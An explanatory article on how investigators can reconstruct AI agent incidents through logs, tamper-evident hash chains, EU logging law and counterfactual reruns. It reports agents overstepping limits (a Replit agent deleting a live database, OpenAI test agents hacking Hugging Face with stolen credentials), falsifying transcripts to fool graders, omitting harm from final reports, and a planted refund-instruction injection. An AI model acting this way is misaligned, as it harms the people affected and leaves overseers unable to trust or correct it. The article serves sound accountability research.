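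A log with the right prompt, model version, temperature and seed may not be enough to repeat a hosted model's choice. It would also need to show how many other people were using the service at that moment, which the user cannot know and the provider has little reason to save. Zhao and colleagues recommend that logs at least record how the provider was running the model. Exact repetition is possible when investigators control the server. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same model reproduced all 99 logged runs from the logged inputs and seeds. Shah also got exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models, Shah's tool measures how often the model repeats its recorded action but does not guarantee that it will.

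### Where the record runs out

Even this is possible only while the model exists. Providers retire old models, and a replay on a successor tests a different model. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the logged inputs and seeds from those 99 runs, it reproduced none of them. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so an investigator may unknowingly test a different version. Sardianos and colleagues think that investigators may then be unable to estimate what the original would have done, and should not claim causation. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers arrange secure access to the original model and its runtime environment for serious incidents.

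Tools pose the opposite problem because they still work. Repeating a recorded payment would send the money twice, and rerunning `db:push` on the live database could delete whatever Lemkin had since put there. Replay avoids this by returning the recorded response instead of calling the tool. If investigators need to run the tool, as in the trading example, Chawla and Koul advise using a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage. Shah's tool excludes real tools with side effects.

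But the log contains responses only to actions that the agent originally took. Suppose investigators block `db:push` and the agent then tries to count the rows in the table. Lemkin's agent may never have requested that count, so the log may not contain it. Inventing a count would determine the outcome of the experiment, because an agent that sees 1,206 executives will behave differently from one that sees none. Investigators therefore need a working copy of the database as it was at that point in the original run.

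Zhao and colleagues measured how much saved sandbox states help in estimating the effect of a gate that refuses a risky action and lets the agent try something else. Their 7,200 logged runs had no gate, so the log contained no examples of what the agent would do after a refusal. From the log alone, they could conclude only that between 10.0 and 45.1 percent of runs would cause harm under one such gate. But the system had also saved the sandbox state before every high-scoring action. The researchers restored those states, issued the refusals and let the agent continue, which gave an estimate of 15.8 percent. When they ran the gate live, 16.5 percent of runs caused harm.

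Someone has to save these states before the incident, and a rule such as "save before every risky action" works only if the monitor detects the risk. In the Replit case, Lemkin's successful rollback means an earlier copy of the database existed. It is unclear whether anyone could have matched it with the files, conversation and memory from the same moment.

### Altered entries and missing entries

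All of this assumes that no one has falsified the log. The company that keeps it may be the one a claimant wants to sue, and an agent with access to a server may be able to edit the files that record its actions. Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD on the assumption that the parties under suspicion produce the log.

Proving that nobody has altered an entry is a familiar problem with a familiar solution. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the one before it:

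*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where *H* is the function that calculates the hash. If someone rewrites entry 40, then *h*₄₀ changes, and so does every code after it. A forger who controls the log could recalculate them all. HANSARD therefore continuously publishes a code that summarizes the log so far, in a public register that allows additions but no changes. The forged log would no longer match the published codes.

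This establishes *integrity*, meaning that the entries are as their recorder wrote them, but not *completeness*. If the recorder had left out `db:push`, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. HANSARD addresses this by giving every channel its own running count. If entry 43 arrives right after entry 41, the system can immediately raise an alarm that 42 is missing. The recorders sit at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory and the delegation of tasks. They are separate programs that do not take instructions from the agents or from anything they record.

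The count covers only channels that pass through a recorder, so an agent that reaches the database by another connection leaves no gap in the numbering. A dishonest recorder could also skip an action without giving it a number. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat this inside a single organization, and rely on comparing records between organizations. If a model provider's log contained 212 calls from a session and the deployer's contained 211, one of them would have to account for the difference.

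HANSARD also requires the deployer to seal a *readiness profile* before the system starts work, a signed and published statement of which channels the system records, which known channels it does not, what it will save for replay and how long it will keep everything. The profile is mainly useful when a record is missing. If it had promised a record of every database command and there was none for 18 July, a court could ask who removed it. If it had listed database commands as unrecorded, the gap would be a known weakness, and the court could ask why the deployer had accepted it.

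The design also limits investigators to hypotheses when they have no sealed recording. Nobody has yet built the complete system, and according to its proposal, the cost at the volume of a busy service is unknown. Chronicle has encouragingly low overhead, but it only saves entries and does not sign or publish them.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains three logging duties, all limited to "high-risk" systems. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or put their name on them, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection,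 can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A general coding agent like Replit's would probably not count as high-risk, so the duties might never apply to a case like Lemkin's.

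They also do not guarantee a log that anyone could replay. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not mention prompts, model versions or tool responses. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. In the Replit case, such a log might contain every command and still not show whether anyone at the company knew that customers were treating an instruction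 as a technical restriction.

Sardianos and colleagues consider six months a short retention period, since lawsuits take longer and intruders can go unnoticed for a long time. They suggest keeping the hashes for years, even if the contents must be deleted sooner. The hashes can prove that a copy someone else has kept is genuine, though they cannot show what happened.

Until the duties apply, how long logs are kept depends mainly on contracts and company policy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider normally kept nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can spend money or use people's accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong. Otherwise,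 someone who discovers a loss after five weeks may find that the provider has deleted its copy and that the only remaining record belongs to the company they want to sue.

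## Can the transcript and the agent's own explanation be trusted?

Even a complete, unaltered log can contain false statements, because the agent wrote much of it. A *transcript* is the part of the log that covers one agent's run. It contains the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. In the Replit case, the public has little more than the agent's messages. The best evidence of how reliable such records are comes from a larger incident a year later.

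### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into pieces of software through a specified vulnerability. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

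Stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI asked for an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that studies the risks of AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free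 access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to examine about the agents' conduct and reasoning. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. In a footnote, the investigators admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgment calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but readers have more reason to rely on their counts than on their tone.

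### Were the records complete?

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those were by agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

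For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for any use of the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a particular agent. Most transcripts were still missing a little activity, and none recorded when individual actions happened. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst in their tests was about nine hours, enough to make an effect appear to come before its cause.

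From the fuller set, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name. They had assumed it was a stage of some joint project. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not read them all. They had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol search the records, label behavior and write well over a thousand pages of summaries. These analysis agents once left out a large amount of data, and once invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

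GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and made up about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt they would have caught one. They checked what they could by hand and think a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have covered the material in six days without AI.

### What the investigators established, and what they did not

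The findings about what the agents did are the firmest, since the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's account of the attack support one another. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

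Motive is harder to establish, and here it can only mean the reasons that agents gave in their written reasoning. An analysis agent labeled 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, the program that would grade them, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions instead, writing that the agents were trying to cheat by finding them online. Its report contains almost no verbatim reasoning, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains, so outsiders cannot compare the evidence for the two accounts.

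Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the main motive, telling the agents how grading worked might have prevented much of the attack, though it would also have encouraged them to cheat. If most agents wanted worked solutions for their own sake, telling them might have prevented less of it.

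The investigators could not say how training had contributed, because the investigation did not cover it. It also did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training since May, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators never learned why many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

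OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased during runs that contributed to the main model. Some of this behavior had earned rewards, which reinforces it. OpenAI also thinks that rewarded use of improvised channels probably made the message board a more obvious idea. Training is therefore a plausible cause, but the increase does not show that the attack would not have happened without those rewards. Testing that would require a similar model trained without them.

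Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this part of the account. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and they could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

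### Falsified transcripts

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7 percent, the agent deliberately falsified steps to show a command that never ran or a result the command did not produce. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed some falsified steps that they found by other means, and skilled falsification would be hard to see in a transcript. They found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier entries.

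OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

A hash chain like HANSARD's would not have exposed these steps, because the recorder would have sealed a false result exactly as it received it. Exposing such a step requires a second record from somewhere the agent does not control. A record of this kind helped link OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and that it had found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account during its investigation.

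### What agents say afterward

Most investigators will have no message board to compare with the transcripts, and may start with the agent's own report of what it did. Wang and colleagues measured how often such reports mention the damage. In their rebuilt incidents, they used code to check the files, databases and sent mail for harm, then compared the results with each agent's final message. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57 percent), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37 percent).

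A reassuring final message is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a session caused harm, and the final message mentions none. If agents never report harm that did not happen, the probability becomes

P(harm | no mention) = (0.5 × 0.57) / (0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.36

for an agent with Gemini's rate, and about 0.27 for one with GPT-5.6-luna's. The message is worth something, but much less than a look at the database.

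These omissions may be failures to notice the hazard rather than lies. An agent that doesn't realize its tests use the live database, for example, may not know it has anything to report. A language model reviewed 164 harmful sessions from two of the tested models and found none in which the agent's text had named the hazard before the harmful action, although in 64 the agent had already read something that revealed it.

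Confessions can be wrong too, as the Replit agent's was about the rollback, so its statement that it "panicked" deserves similar caution. When asked why it did something, a model writes an answer that fits the conversation so far. It can reread its earlier text, but it has no log of the computation that produced the command.

### What agents write before they act

Reasoning written before an action, which developers call the *chain of thought*, is better evidence because it could at least have influenced the choice. Ezell and colleagues count it among the useful but sensitive information that public incident reports leave out. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer.

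In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one answer, and find cases in which the hint changes the model's choice. They then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Their reasoning mentioned relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. An investigator who read only the reasoning would usually have missed that the hint was a but-for cause of the answer.

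Some of the text may also come too late to affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work from the same year in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests for this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows. The text's causal role depended on how difficult the task was.

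Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the study used only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice test. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, two 2025 studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This is probably a reason to place more trust in the Hugging Face transcripts, since an agent can hardly plan a break-in over several days without written reasoning. It is a weaker reason to trust the transcript of a routine decision to run a project's tests, which takes very little thought.

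The Hugging Face case also shows how useful this text can be. Investigators could not have learned from the commands alone that agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, or that some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. OpenAI found the agents very explicit about trying to deceive the graders. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents trying to disguise their reasoning and found none, even though many wanted to falsify their actions. They are not sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. If so, other developers' agents might be less open.

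So the agent's reasoning is a good source of leads, provided that investigators check each one against other evidence. In the Replit case, they might be able to confirm from the database log that the agent's query returned zero rows, but not that the agent ran the command because of that result. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' statements consistent with their behavior, describes a way to test the reason too, which is to change the factor the model cited as decisive and see whether its behavior changes as its reasoning implies. In this case, investigators would show the agent a table that contains rows and let it choose again.

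### Which evidence to trust first

When sources conflict about what happened, it makes sense to prefer the ones that the agent had the least power to shape:

1. **The state of the environment**, such as database rows, files, sent mail and account balances. This shows whether there was harm, but often not which step caused it.
2. **Independent logs**, kept by systems that the agent could not alter, such as a bank's payment records. These can show the order of events and where a command came from. Investigators have to confirm the independence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out late deletions.
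3. **The transcript's commands and results.** These show what the agent asked for and what it apparently saw, but investigators should confirm any result that the case depends on.
4. **The agent's account.** Reasoning from before the action counts for more than an explanation given afterward. Either can suggest why the agent acted, which the other sources rarely show, but neither should settle a disputed fact.

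Most of what the public knows about the Replit deletion, including the claim that the database already looked empty, comes from the bottom of this list.

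## How does rerunning a step show whether it mattered?

To find out whether a step mattered, investigators can change it, rerun the agent from that point many times and count how often the harm still occurs. A transcript can suggest which step led to the harm, but it cannot show what would have happened without that step.

### Five ways to change a run

Shah's Causal Agent Replay treats each action as a random draw that depends on everything the model has read so far, and it offers five interventions:

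| Intervention | What investigators do | Example from the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Let the same model choose again from the same input | Let the model react to the empty query result again |
| Force an action | Put an action of their own in place of the original | Count the rows instead of running `db:push` |
| Replace a result | Change what a tool returned | Return a query result that contains rows |
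| Edit the history | Change earlier text in the model's input | Remove Lemkin's freeze |
| Swap the model | Let another model decide from that step on | Put a newer model in charge |

Redrawing the step changes the least, since the model receives the same input as before. The step's effect is 1 minus the fraction of reruns in which the harm returns, so it is 0.7 if the harm returns in 30 percent of reruns and 0 if it returns in all of them.

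Editing the history is harder to do cleanly. Removing the freeze also shortens the conversation, which might change what the model does. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore includes replacing a passage with neutral text of the same length among the edits investigators can use. The apparent author of a passage can also matter. In one experiment the paper cites, moving a wrong claim word for word from the model's own thoughts into a message from a user or tool made models 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it. The edited history also has to match the state of the environment. If investigators delete a destructive command from the history but leave the tables empty, the agent faces a situation that fits neither version of events.

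### The last step where choosing again helps

Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The third step moves the money, but it only carries out what the agent decided in the second step.

Redrawing can locate that decision, but redrawing an early step also makes the agent redo all its later choices. In an invented example, the lookup is harmless and the model would decide on a refund 30 percent of the time if it chose again. Redrawing the decision has an effect of 0.7, and so does redrawing the lookup, because the agent then has to decide again. Redrawing the third step has almost no effect, since an agent that has decided on a refund will issue it.

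We therefore cannot distinguish the lookup from the decision by the size of the effect. Shah places the cause at the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the reruns) excludes zero. Here, that step is the decision. Shah calls it the *point of commitment* because choosing again after it no longer changes the outcome. With too few reruns, the rule can pick a step that is too early, because a modest effect late in the run may not be distinguishable from chance.

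### When the harm needed two mistakes

Suppose that an agent first connects to the live database instead of a copy, and then runs a destructive command. Rows disappear only if it does both, and the model makes each mistake with probability 0.3 when it chooses again. Let *v* be the probability of harm when investigators keep some of the original actions and redraw the others:

- *v*(both kept) = 1
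- *v*(only the first kept) = *v*(only the second kept) = 0.3
- *v*(neither kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Redrawing both steps lowers the probability of harm from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing only one lowers it from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two single-step effects add up to 1.4, more than the total, because the harm needed both steps and preventing it is counted in full for each. If the other step is already redrawn, redrawing the remaining one lowers the probability only from 0.3 to 0.09, an effect of 0.21. Those two effects add up to 0.42, less than the total.

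The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. With two steps, this gives

(0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

for each, and the shares add up to 0.91 as they should. Shah tested the method on a simulated run of this kind with an irrelevant third step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total of 0.909.

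The point-of-commitment rule works less well here. If investigators redraw the first step and let the agent continue, they redraw the second as well, so the measured effect is 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second. Investigators using the rule would pick out the destructive command only because it came later, although the two mistakes matter equally.

The shares only divide up the fall in risk that comes from choosing again. A share of 0.455 is not the probability that a step caused the harm, and it does not determine how a court should divide the damages. Each mistake is still a but-for cause, since avoiding either one would have saved the rows.

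Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A run of 20 steps has more than a million combinations of kept and redrawn steps, so Shah samples some of the possible orders, up to a fixed limit. A recorded action may make no sense once an earlier step has changed, for example if it deletes a file that the agent didn't create in the rerun. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) avoids this by keeping a recorded action only while the situation matches the original, and otherwise letting the agent choose again.

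Shah validated Causal Agent Replay only on two simulated causal models, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out. The right answers were known in advance, so these tests were enough to check the arithmetic, but they don't show how accurate the tool is on real incidents.

### A mistake the model always makes

Redrawing a step compares the action with what the same model usually does. Suppose a model always runs a project's tests before it finishes, and the tests wipe the live database. In 100 reruns, it runs the tests and deletes the rows every time. The rate of data loss is 1 with both the original step and the redrawn ones, so the step's measured effect is 1 − 1 = 0, and its Shapley share is also 0. But if investigators force the agent to check which database the tests use, and it then stops, the rows survive and the measured effect is 1 − 0 = 1.

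This is a serious weakness for assigning blame. The more consistently a model makes a mistake, the less redrawing attributes the harm to that mistake, even though consistent mistakes are the ones a developer could most easily have found in testing. A result of zero only means that the harm did not depend on an unlucky draw.

Li and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement action matters with a small game in which an agent must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used Shapley values to divide the credit among the 13 actions in a successful run. When random actions replaced the agent's, the credit was spread almost evenly, because nearly every action had to be right. They then divided the credit for the same run using replacements from a program that always takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door now got almost no credit, because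 the program would have taken them anyway. The credit went to the steps the program could not have managed, such as picking up the key and opening the door.

Investigators who report a step's effect have to state what they replaced the action with. They can resample the action from the same model to learn whether the agent was unlucky. If they want to know whether competence would have avoided the harm, the replacement has to come from a competent actor, and choosing that actor is a separate problem.

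### Recovery by chance

Even with the right replacement, a rerun may end well by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 54 successful runs by teams of agents working on web tasks and repeated each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once. This suggests that a failed run can also succeed when repeated with nothing changed.

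The control for this is a *placebo rerun*, which starts from the same step but keeps the agent's original action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) built a benchmark around it. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. A program compared the final state of the shop with the correct one, so no person or model had to judge the result.

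Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that were hard to recover from by luck. The agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and had succeeded in at most one of five placebo reruns from its first irreversible action. They then gave each failed run to 13 models, the *diagnosers*, and told them that it had failed but not why. Each diagnoser had to name one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They also ran five placebo reruns from the same step. The score, which they call causal repair, is

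success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

They removed or shortened any free text in the replacement, so that a diagnoser could not simply send the agent instructions.

Grok 4.7 was the highest-scoring diagnoser, at +51.3 percentage points (confidence interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3, but reached +47.4 at a higher reasoning setting. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another. Five of the failures were never repaired by any diagnoser.

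The placebo was necessary because agents sometimes recovered by chance. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and kept the original actions, the agents succeeded in 27.7 percent of the reruns. An investigator who had changed an irrelevant detail at those steps would have seen more than a quarter of the reruns succeed without having fixed anything. Chance recovery was rarer at the steps the diagnosers chose, ranging from 19 percent in the first quarter of a run to zero at the last step.

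In one of the 62 runs, the agent handled a customer's late-delivery claim in 44 steps but sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine diagnosers replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five reruns for each, compared with one of five placebo reruns. Three others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in one to three of five reruns, compared with none of the placebo reruns. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five reruns failed. Three of the five placebo reruns from that step succeeded, which showed that the change was harmful and not just useless.

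### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also had five models monitor the same 62 runs, mixed with 25 successful ones, as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, each model could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run and was not told how the run would end.

Four of the five models had also served as diagnosers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it explained the failures afterward, but only +30.6 when it tried to prevent them. The other three showed no significant difference between the two roles. Sol tended to intervene early. In 81 percent of the failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, while the other models did so in 41 to 48 percent. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

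One model out of four is weak evidence for a general gap, but the distinction between diagnosis and supervision matters in an investigation. A diagnoser knows that harm occurred and can search backward for the reason, while someone supervising the agent at the time had neither advantage. If the alleged fault is a failure to supervise, investigators should test what a supervisor could have done with the information available then, and count how often the same supervisor would have interrupted runs that were going well.

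### Why human labels are a weaker test

Most earlier benchmarks scored a diagnosis by whether it matched a label. The first for teams of agents was Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Its definition of the decisive error is counterfactual. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ* be the original run and *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ the same run with the action at step *t* corrected. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

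*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

But three experts judged which step met the definition by reading the logs of 184 failures, without running the corrected versions. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The definition also assumes that the actions after step *t* are corrected, whereas in a rerun the same agent continues and may make another mistake.

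In 2025, the best automated method found the labeled step in only 14.2 percent of cases, but that figure is now out of date. *Who&When Pro*, a successor benchmark from 2026, contains 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. By October 2026, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) described the single-agent part of the benchmark as nearly saturated.

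With inserted errors, the labeled step is known to have changed the outcome, but these errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that help a model locate the inserted error without checking whether anything is wrong. High scores on this benchmark therefore do not show that a model could find the cause of a real incident.

A different problem with human labels is that competent people disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked the steps that led to each of 289 failures, and they disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. Often they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept going straight to code.

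Definitions of the decisive error also differ. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the invention, because correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check, because until then the system could still have recovered.

A diagnoser can also match the labels by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step without examining the run. It matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time on the data they examined, but its accuracy fell to near chance where replay could confirm the decisive step. In their own collection of customer-service runs, only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, meaning an action after which the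 goal could no longer be reached. In the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible, so the label marks the point where it gave up, near the end of the run. A deleted database is more like the 66, because a particular action did the damage.

Canale and Soulis tested the same shortcut under their own scoring by making GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step every time, while leaving it free to choose the replacement action. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. They also re-ranked the models, using the step that most other diagnosers chose as the label. GPT-6 Astra came first in that ranking but eighth by causal repair, which suggests that a diagnoser can be good at naming the step others would name but less good at finding a change that works.

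### How many reruns are enough?

Replacing labels with reruns helps only if the reruns give stable answers. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, checked this by doing the whole experiment twice. The agent, built on a small model with 7 billion parameters, played a text game about household tasks. Zhang selected 172 decisions from 43 of its runs, four from each. For every decision there were five versions, one with the original action and four with alternatives, and 16 reruns of each version. With the second, independent round, this came to

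172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 reruns

The effect of a decision was the success rate with the original action minus the average success rate with the four alternatives. Across the 172 decisions, the effects measured in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.736, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the decisions from most to least important, was 0.330. A few decisions with large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the order of the rest is mostly noise, which is probably what happened here. Increasing the reruns per version from one to 16 raised the ordinary correlation from 0.236 to 0.736, but the rank correlation only from 0.236 to 0.330.

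The order was more stable within a single run, which is what an investigator cares about. In the 29 runs where Zhang could calculate a rank correlation, the median was 0.600. In the other 14 runs, all the measured effects in at least one round were equal, so there was no order to compare.

Very few individual effects were clear. In one round, only 3 of the 172 had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and in the other only 1 did. Many of the decisions may have made little difference, but the intervals were also wide, typically spanning 59 percentage points.

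A rough calculation shows why. If success rates are near 50 percent and investigators do *n* reruns with the original action and *n* with a replacement, the margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / *n*)

When the harm occurs in about half of reruns, the 95% margin of error on the difference between placebo reruns and reruns with the replacement is about 62 percentage points for 5 reruns of each kind, 35 points for 16 and 10 points for 200. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over 62 failures, but an investigator usually has a single run to explain. A large effect needs fewer reruns. If the harm returns in all of 20 placebo reruns and in none of 20 with the replacement, chance is an implausible explanation.

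Zhang also tested whether scoring the steps helps in choosing where to intervene. In 30 failed runs, the two best scoring methods each picked a step, and the alternative action that had done best there in the first round was tested in the second. It raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. But the scored steps beat randomly chosen steps by only 3.33 percentage points using the same procedure, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The reruns therefore found actions that helped, but didn't show that the scores had found the steps that mattered most. These results come from one small model in one game and could be better or worse for a current coding agent.

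Adding reruns also doesn't correct a bad restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state did not include the position of the random-number generator. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. An investigator would have missed the error by checking only final outcomes, which never differed in this test, or by comparing unchanged reruns only with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who makes a causal claim from reruns to report how well an unchanged rerun matches the original run.

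### Repairing a run is not the same as finding its cause

If many faithful reruns show that a replacement action clearly prevents the harm, then the harm was still avoidable at that step, but the trouble did not necessarily begin there. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 can repair the run, and so can entering the right amount at step 40. Their benchmark accepts either correction, since an operator mostly wants one that works.

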